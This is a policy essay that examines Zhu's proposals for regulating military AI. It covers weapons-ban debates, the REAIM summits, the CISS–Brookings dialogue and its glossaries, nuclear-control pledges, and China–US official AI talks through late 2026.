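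Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and systems whose effects people cannot understand, predict or control. His proposal partly answers the problem of definition because it does not depend on listing forbidden technologies. It also weakens another objection in the journal review, that a full ban would hold back civilian AI. A ban on using software to target people need not stop a company from using similar software to sort parcels, just as the ban on blinding lasers did not end laser surgery.

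In their March 2023 report, Zhu and Su say that a ban on military AI seems to lack a sufficient public base, but they also cite a 2021 Ipsos poll in 28 countries in which 61 per cent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported them. Opposition was 55 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in China. Most respondents therefore agreed with the campaigners, though they may not care enough to put pressure on their governments.

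The hardest objection to answer is that autonomous weapons are militarily useful. Bode and colleagues, including Qiao-Franco, argue that a treaty would be valuable even if China, Russia and the United States stayed out, and that willing countries could negotiate it outside the CCW. The landmine treaty began this way and still lacks all three. Løvold now recommends the same course. But dozens of countries made or used mines, so a treaty among willing states could remove many of them, whereas the most advanced autonomous weapons are likely to come from the countries least willing to sign.

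### Why Zhu prefers agreements on particular cases

Zhu and colleagues forecast that no route will win soon, because each has committed supporters who keep obstructing or helping the others. Some engineers join weapons programmes, while others join campaigns against them. Governments can relieve moral pressure without accepting a ban by publishing principles, promising restraint, claiming that better technology will comply more closely with the law, or placing autonomous weapons in the deep sea, far from civilians.

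Zhu and his co-authors therefore suggest starting with situations that could really occur. In their example, an AI weapon attacks troops stationed near a dam, the dam collapses, and the flood kills civilians downstream. Governments could agree to prevent this without settling what an autonomous weapon is.

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already partly covers this example. It restricts attacks on dams and on military targets near them, although the United States has never joined it. A new agreement would have to add something specific to AI, such as a duty to load the locations of protected sites into a weapon's software and test that the weapon avoids them. Zhu and colleagues also recognise that an army could label its own bases as civilian sites to escape attack. They ask how anyone would verify compliance but do not answer.

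Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, has also proposed something more modest than a treaty: a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* reports the Tsinghua lecture in which he made the proposal. Geiss called a global convention unrealistic for now but said that countries broadly agreed on core principles, including human control over force. His moratorium would combine government restraint with norms set by experts, the kind of overlap that Zhu and colleagues anticipated.

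### From weapons to conduct at the REAIM summits

The first REAIM summit drew more than 2,000 people from 100 countries, and more than 60 countries endorsed its call to action. Zhu and Su noticed that speakers wanted to regulate how armies behave rather than which weapons they own. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, welcomed this as a new trend in arms control.

Zhu and Su suggest three reasons for the change. Nobody has defined the technology well enough to say which weapons to limit. Advanced countries may want to secure their lead before accepting limits on equipment. And a country that develops the language and methods of "responsible AI" early can shape the rules for everyone else.

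Their suspicion that non-binding rules favor powerful states has some support, because a government can change its own code of conduct whenever it likes. The Pentagon presented its directive on autonomous weapons at the summit as a sign of American openness. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive, and by late September the government had not published the new version. Several provisions of the old directive resembled the safeguards that American diplomats were deleting in Geneva.

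Zhu and Su are less convincing when they defend China. An American official complained that neither China nor Russia had publicly explained how it made sure its military AI was safe and reliable. They reply that the United States has more experience and so naturally writes its rules sooner. That may explain a delay, but they do not name a Chinese procedure that would answer the complaint.

Support for rules of conduct has not grown at later summits. About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Rules of conduct may be easier to draft than limits on weapons, but many governments still do not want to sign them.

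### The charge that Washington builds clubs against China

Zhu and Su argue that the United States uses Western-led "small circles" to write AI rules and marginalize China. Their main example is the AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019, which came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, praised the OECD version as reflecting the values of the United States and like-minded democracies.

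China nevertheless took part in adopting the G20 principles, as Zhu and Su's own diagram shows. The G20 works by consensus, so China could have objected. Zhu and Su could fairly complain that others had written most of the text before China joined the negotiations, which put China at a disadvantage in drafting but did not exclude it.

Zhu and Su's account of the Global Partnership on AI also complicates the charge, because the group had an anti-Chinese purpose for some of its supporters but the United States did not design it. France and Canada proposed the group, and the White House at first opposed it as too cautious and a duplicate of the OECD's work. A French minister argued that common rules would keep Western countries from copying China's use of AI to control its population. Zhu and Su conclude that Washington joined to avoid losing influence over the rules and to misrepresent Chinese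 AI.

The charge is strongest for security groupings that China does not belong to, such as NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia). But allies have long coordinated their weapons, and an agreement on how their systems exchange data does not set rules for the rest of the world.

REAIM's record counts against the charge that the United States uses such meetings to control the rules. Zhu and Su do not mention that China attended the first summit and endorsed its call to action. China then declined to endorse the documents from Seoul and A Coruña. The United States did not sign the A Coruña declaration either, which would be odd if the charge were true. In the CCW, where China has the same vote as every other state, the United States worked alongside Russia to weaken the text.

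In his November 2023 interview, Zhu worried that strong countries go first and set the rules for AI. He wanted AI's benefits to reach everyone, and recommended helping developing countries with infrastructure, training, joint research and access to markets. He credited China's Global AI Governance Initiative with giving those countries a part in making the rules. Chinese officials still make this argument, and Sun put it more forcefully in his October 2026 speech, when he opposed "small circle" governance alliances and called for the UN to play its proper role. However, according to figures in Zhu's report with Su, China, the United States, the European Union and Britain produce most published AI research, so China is also one of the strong countries that went first.

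## The CISS–Brookings dialogue and his proposals for China–US talks

Zhu's proposals for talks between China and the United States draw on an unofficial dialogue about AI and international security between CISS and the Brookings Institution. Fu Ying started it in 2019 with John Allen, then president of Brookings. Allen also co-wrote the article on "hyperwar" that Zhu used in his 2021 report. Xiao and Zhu describe the dialogue in their April 2024 article, but they mistakenly call Allen a retired admiral; he was a Marine Corps general.

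### How the dialogue works

The teams meet in person in third countries and met online during the pandemic, according to the transcript of a public event at Brookings (2025). Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

Xiao and Zhu write that the teams met twice a year even when relations between the two countries were at their lowest. The published counts suggest that they missed one meeting. Zhu counted five rounds by December 2021 and CISS counted seven by August 2023, when two a year would have produced eight. The total reached nine by February 2024 and 14 by June 2026, so the teams again met about twice a year between those dates.

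Both think tanks invite official observers to these talks and send summaries to their governments. The Chinese experts who worked on terminology in 2024 included two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces.

The experts began with target identification, the laws of war, training data and the security of AI systems. They had few real cases of military AI to study, so they invented scenarios. These included lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and a large AI model that helps a commander make decisions in battle. Invented scenarios let experts discuss what a commander should do without revealing what their own armed forces can do. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson points out that any set of scenarios is incomplete because nobody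 can foresee every way a crisis might start.

### What the record shows of Zhu's part

Zhu based his 2021 report partly on the findings of the first five rounds. He reported that experienced soldiers and diplomats had shown some worry about a war that neither country wanted, although this was not the main topic.

The best evidence that he belonged to the project is CISS's interim report from April, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). It lists him among 17 named members of the Chinese team and notes that a few others preferred to stay anonymous. It does not show who attended which meeting.

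Zhu is not on the list of 14 people who prepared the Chinese glossary of August 2024, although he had publicly proposed a glossary three years earlier. (The list includes Zhu Qichao, a different scholar.) He is not among the six contributors to a March 2026 CISS collection on the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, which followed a meeting with Brookings in Munich that February. He is also absent from the June 2026 collection. He was a named member of the team in 2024 and wrote about its work, but his part in any particular discussion is unknown.

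### One glossary becomes two

In 2021 Zhu proposed that Chinese and American scholars write an AI glossary together, modeled on a nuclear security glossary that scientists from the two countries had published in 2008. He also wanted the scholars to exchange translations of official documents and explain them to each other. He was optimistic because a survey of academic definitions had shown few disagreements, though the two teams' own research differed clearly on some terms.

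The teams set up a terminology group at their seventh round, and it first met in August 2023. CISS eventually proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. Xiao and Zhu report "consensus on 25 terms", but the meeting records suggest that the teams agreed on a list of terms rather than on their meanings. In September 2023, CISS (2023) called the 25 "overlapping entries" and said the experts still had to discuss how to interpret them. By the Munich round of February 2024, they had discussed six.

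The experts had planned a joint glossary, but in August 2024 each side published its own. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has 26 entries, many taken from Chinese standards and military reference books. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) relies heavily on Pentagon documents and warns that its definitions are not official.

The differences matter most for human control. The American entry requires operators to make informed decisions, to know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to act lawfully, and to use a tested weapon they have been trained to handle. An officer could meet these conditions and still launch a weapon that later picks its own target. The Chinese entry has a person confirm the decision at critical points, including just before the strike. It is stricter on paper, but CISS describes it as the experts'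 own understanding of a term the Chinese military does not officially use.

Xiao and Zhu say that the teams could not agree on how autonomy differs from intelligence, and the two glossaries help explain why. CISS defines intelligent weapons partly by their ability to make some decisions autonomously. Brookings defines intelligence in unmanned systems as a kind of autonomous capability. Both definitions of intelligence therefore depend on autonomy, but a system can have much of one and little of the other. A missile that homes in on any radar signal can find its own target with hardly any AI, while software that recommends targets to a general may use very advanced AI but not fire any weapons itself. Arms control rules written only for autonomy or only for intelligence would therefore leave out one of these systems.

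Both sides have since moved on to the risks of AI. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, they proposed 20 risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). One of the later entries is "loss of control", which Brookings applies when people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. CISS's definition, in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers any system that fails to follow the objectives people intended. A navigation fault that people could easily correct might therefore count as loss of control under CISS's definition but as a malfunction under Brookings's.

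This is close to what Zhu asked for, but the nuclear text he used as a model was a joint one. Negotiators can use two parallel glossaries to identify a dispute over meaning, but not to settle it.

### Restraint and the nuclear pledge

Zhu's most ambitious proposal in 2021 was that China and the United States show restraint in developing, deploying and using AI weapons, and soon set firm limits. He noted that most experts' proposals would ban machines that evolve by themselves, machines that attack people autonomously, and the use of AI in nuclear weapons.

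He asked much more of the United States than of China. He wrote that Washington should stop looking for ways to put AI into offensive weapons, and he criticised its shift from defending its computer networks to attacking others'. For China, he suggested that the care its government already claimed to take with nuclear forces, including staff training, might be the right standard, which left unclear what China would give up.

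In the last paragraph of the 2023 journal review, Zhu and colleagues offer a narrower and more balanced idea, suggesting that the two governments could both agree not to hand nuclear command and control to AI. Twenty months later, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Nothing connects the leaders' statement to the review, and the idea that people should keep control of nuclear launch decisions was not new. The review quotes an American general, Jack Shanahan, who promised this in 2019.

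The statement also covers less than the review proposed. Nuclear command and control includes the sensors, software and communications that leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. Biden and Xi spoke only about the final decision. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would not have broken the agreement. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow who takes part in the dialogue, writes in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues that a complete ban on AI in these systems is unrealistic and that AI may have benefits there. He recommends examining each step of a nuclear decision to find where both countries would accept a limit. Such limits are probably more useful than a general pledge, though much harder to negotiate.

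Zhu and his co-authors admit they do not know how the two countries could come to trust each other's promises. The 2024 statement is also a weak signal by the standard they apply to American assurances, because neither side can check whether the other is keeping to it.

It also leaves out AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear command, a danger that Zhu rated very highly in 2021. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence who wrote one of the replies to Sisson, has proposed a second pledge to cover such attacks, under which neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications.

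### Military AI and the official agenda

In 2021, Zhu also proposed that China and the United States discuss military AI in official talks. That July, the US deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, had visited China and called for "guardrails" to keep rivalry from turning into conflict, and Beijing had answered with lists of demands. Zhu thought the two governments could start with documents they had already published, such as China's position paper on military AI and the Pentagon's ethical principles. He conceded that politics might prevent such talks.

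Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to set up government talks on AI. Shortly before the first meeting, Xiao and Zhu predicted that general AI governance would get onto the agenda more easily than military AI. They thought talks specifically about military AI were unlikely because an American election was coming and Washington's China policy was uncertain.

The forecast was right about the meeting, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Sun, it covered the technology's risks, global governance and other matters of concern to both sides. But the nuclear statement came only six months later, on the most sensitive military question. The leaders could agree on one sentence because it required no inspections and revealed no secrets, whereas a working group on military AI would have had to discuss actual systems.

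Official talks then lapsed. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. The two governments held its first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade talks are an unlikely place to discuss weapons in detail, so holding the dialogue there also fits the forecast.

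During Xi's visit to the United States later that month, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", which has no entry in either glossary, instead of "artificial intelligence".

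Military AI came up again when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that the understanding covers only major decisions and that neither side has explained how it will work.

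The word "involved" is broad enough to cover both an operator who approves a list of targets in a few seconds and a commander who launched the weapon an hour earlier. The experts' two entries on human control show how much interpretations could differ, and officials could use them to work out what the leaders meant.

As of early December 2026, Zhu's proposal is partly in place. The two countries have an official AI dialogue, an agreement to open an incident channel and two broad statements by their leaders about human control. There is no public sign that they hold regular official talks about military AI. The wider setting is also difficult. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain (Ng, *Trump,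 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### Classifying weapons from the outside

Xiao and Zhu also suggest a research project for the unofficial talks. Experts would devise a scale for the autonomy and intelligence of weapons, then use public information to place real weapons on it. This could give arms control a common starting point without asking either military for secrets.

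Kahl's objection to arms control for AI applies directly here. Agreements work best when each side can tell military technology from civilian technology, which is hard with AI because the same software may be used in both military and civilian networks. Outsiders can also hardly tell which military drones or satellites contain AI. Inspectors could look inside, but a government might fear that they would find weaknesses or steal secrets.

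A software update could move a drone several places up the scale without changing its appearance. Many systems also let operators choose how much autonomy to allow, so the same weapon might rank differently from one day to the next. Public sources can show what a manufacturer advertises or what a military laboratory is trying to build, but they rarely show which autonomous functions a unit used in combat, as in the unresolved dispute over the Kargu-2 drones in Libya. The two teams would also first have to agree on how autonomy differs from intelligence, which they have not managed to do.

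Kahl's objection means the scale cannot be used to check compliance, but it is a less serious problem for research. Experts could classify weapons by their advertised capabilities, record their confidence in each classification, and find out where Chinese and American judgements differ. Xiao and Zhu propose the scale as research and do not claim that it would verify a treaty.

Kahl himself does not give up on cooperation. Several of his own suggestions avoid the problem because they concern behaviour that the other side can see or documents that it can read:

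- Each country would announce exercises with drone swarms in advance and share safety lessons afterwards.
- They would exchange their procedures for testing military AI, but not the code.
- In peacetime encounters at sea or in the air, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons.

The last of these is still hard to verify, but it covers a specific situation in which both militaries have reason to avoid an accident. Zhu and his co-authors likewise argued for agreements on particular cases in 2023.

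### What unofficial talks can and cannot do

Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the CISS–Brookings dialogue, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the experts "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". The published glossaries support this. An article in China-US Focus makes the bolder claim that unofficial channels, including this one, laid an important foundation for talks between the governments.

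The dialogue may have influenced the leaders' decision to start official talks, since officials observed the meetings and received the summaries. But the fact that the dialogue came first does not prove that it did, and both governments had their own reasons to talk about AI. CISS's interim report mentions the decision without claiming that the dialogue led to it.

Sun supports the project but is more sceptical. In his reply to Sisson, he argues that even the best technical schemes for ranking risks will not bring stability without political trust and legal rules. The experts' record is consistent with this. They kept meeting while the official AI talks lapsed, but they could not restart those talks, and they have no power to settle the dispute over chips or open a weapons programme to inspection.

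They can still do preparatory work that officials may later need. The new incident channel, for instance, won't help much if Beijing reports a malfunction and Washington takes it for an attack. Kahl has proposed that the two countries draw up a shared list of the ways military AI can fail and standard procedures for telling each other when it does. Experts could draft both without access to secrets, though only the governments could implement them.
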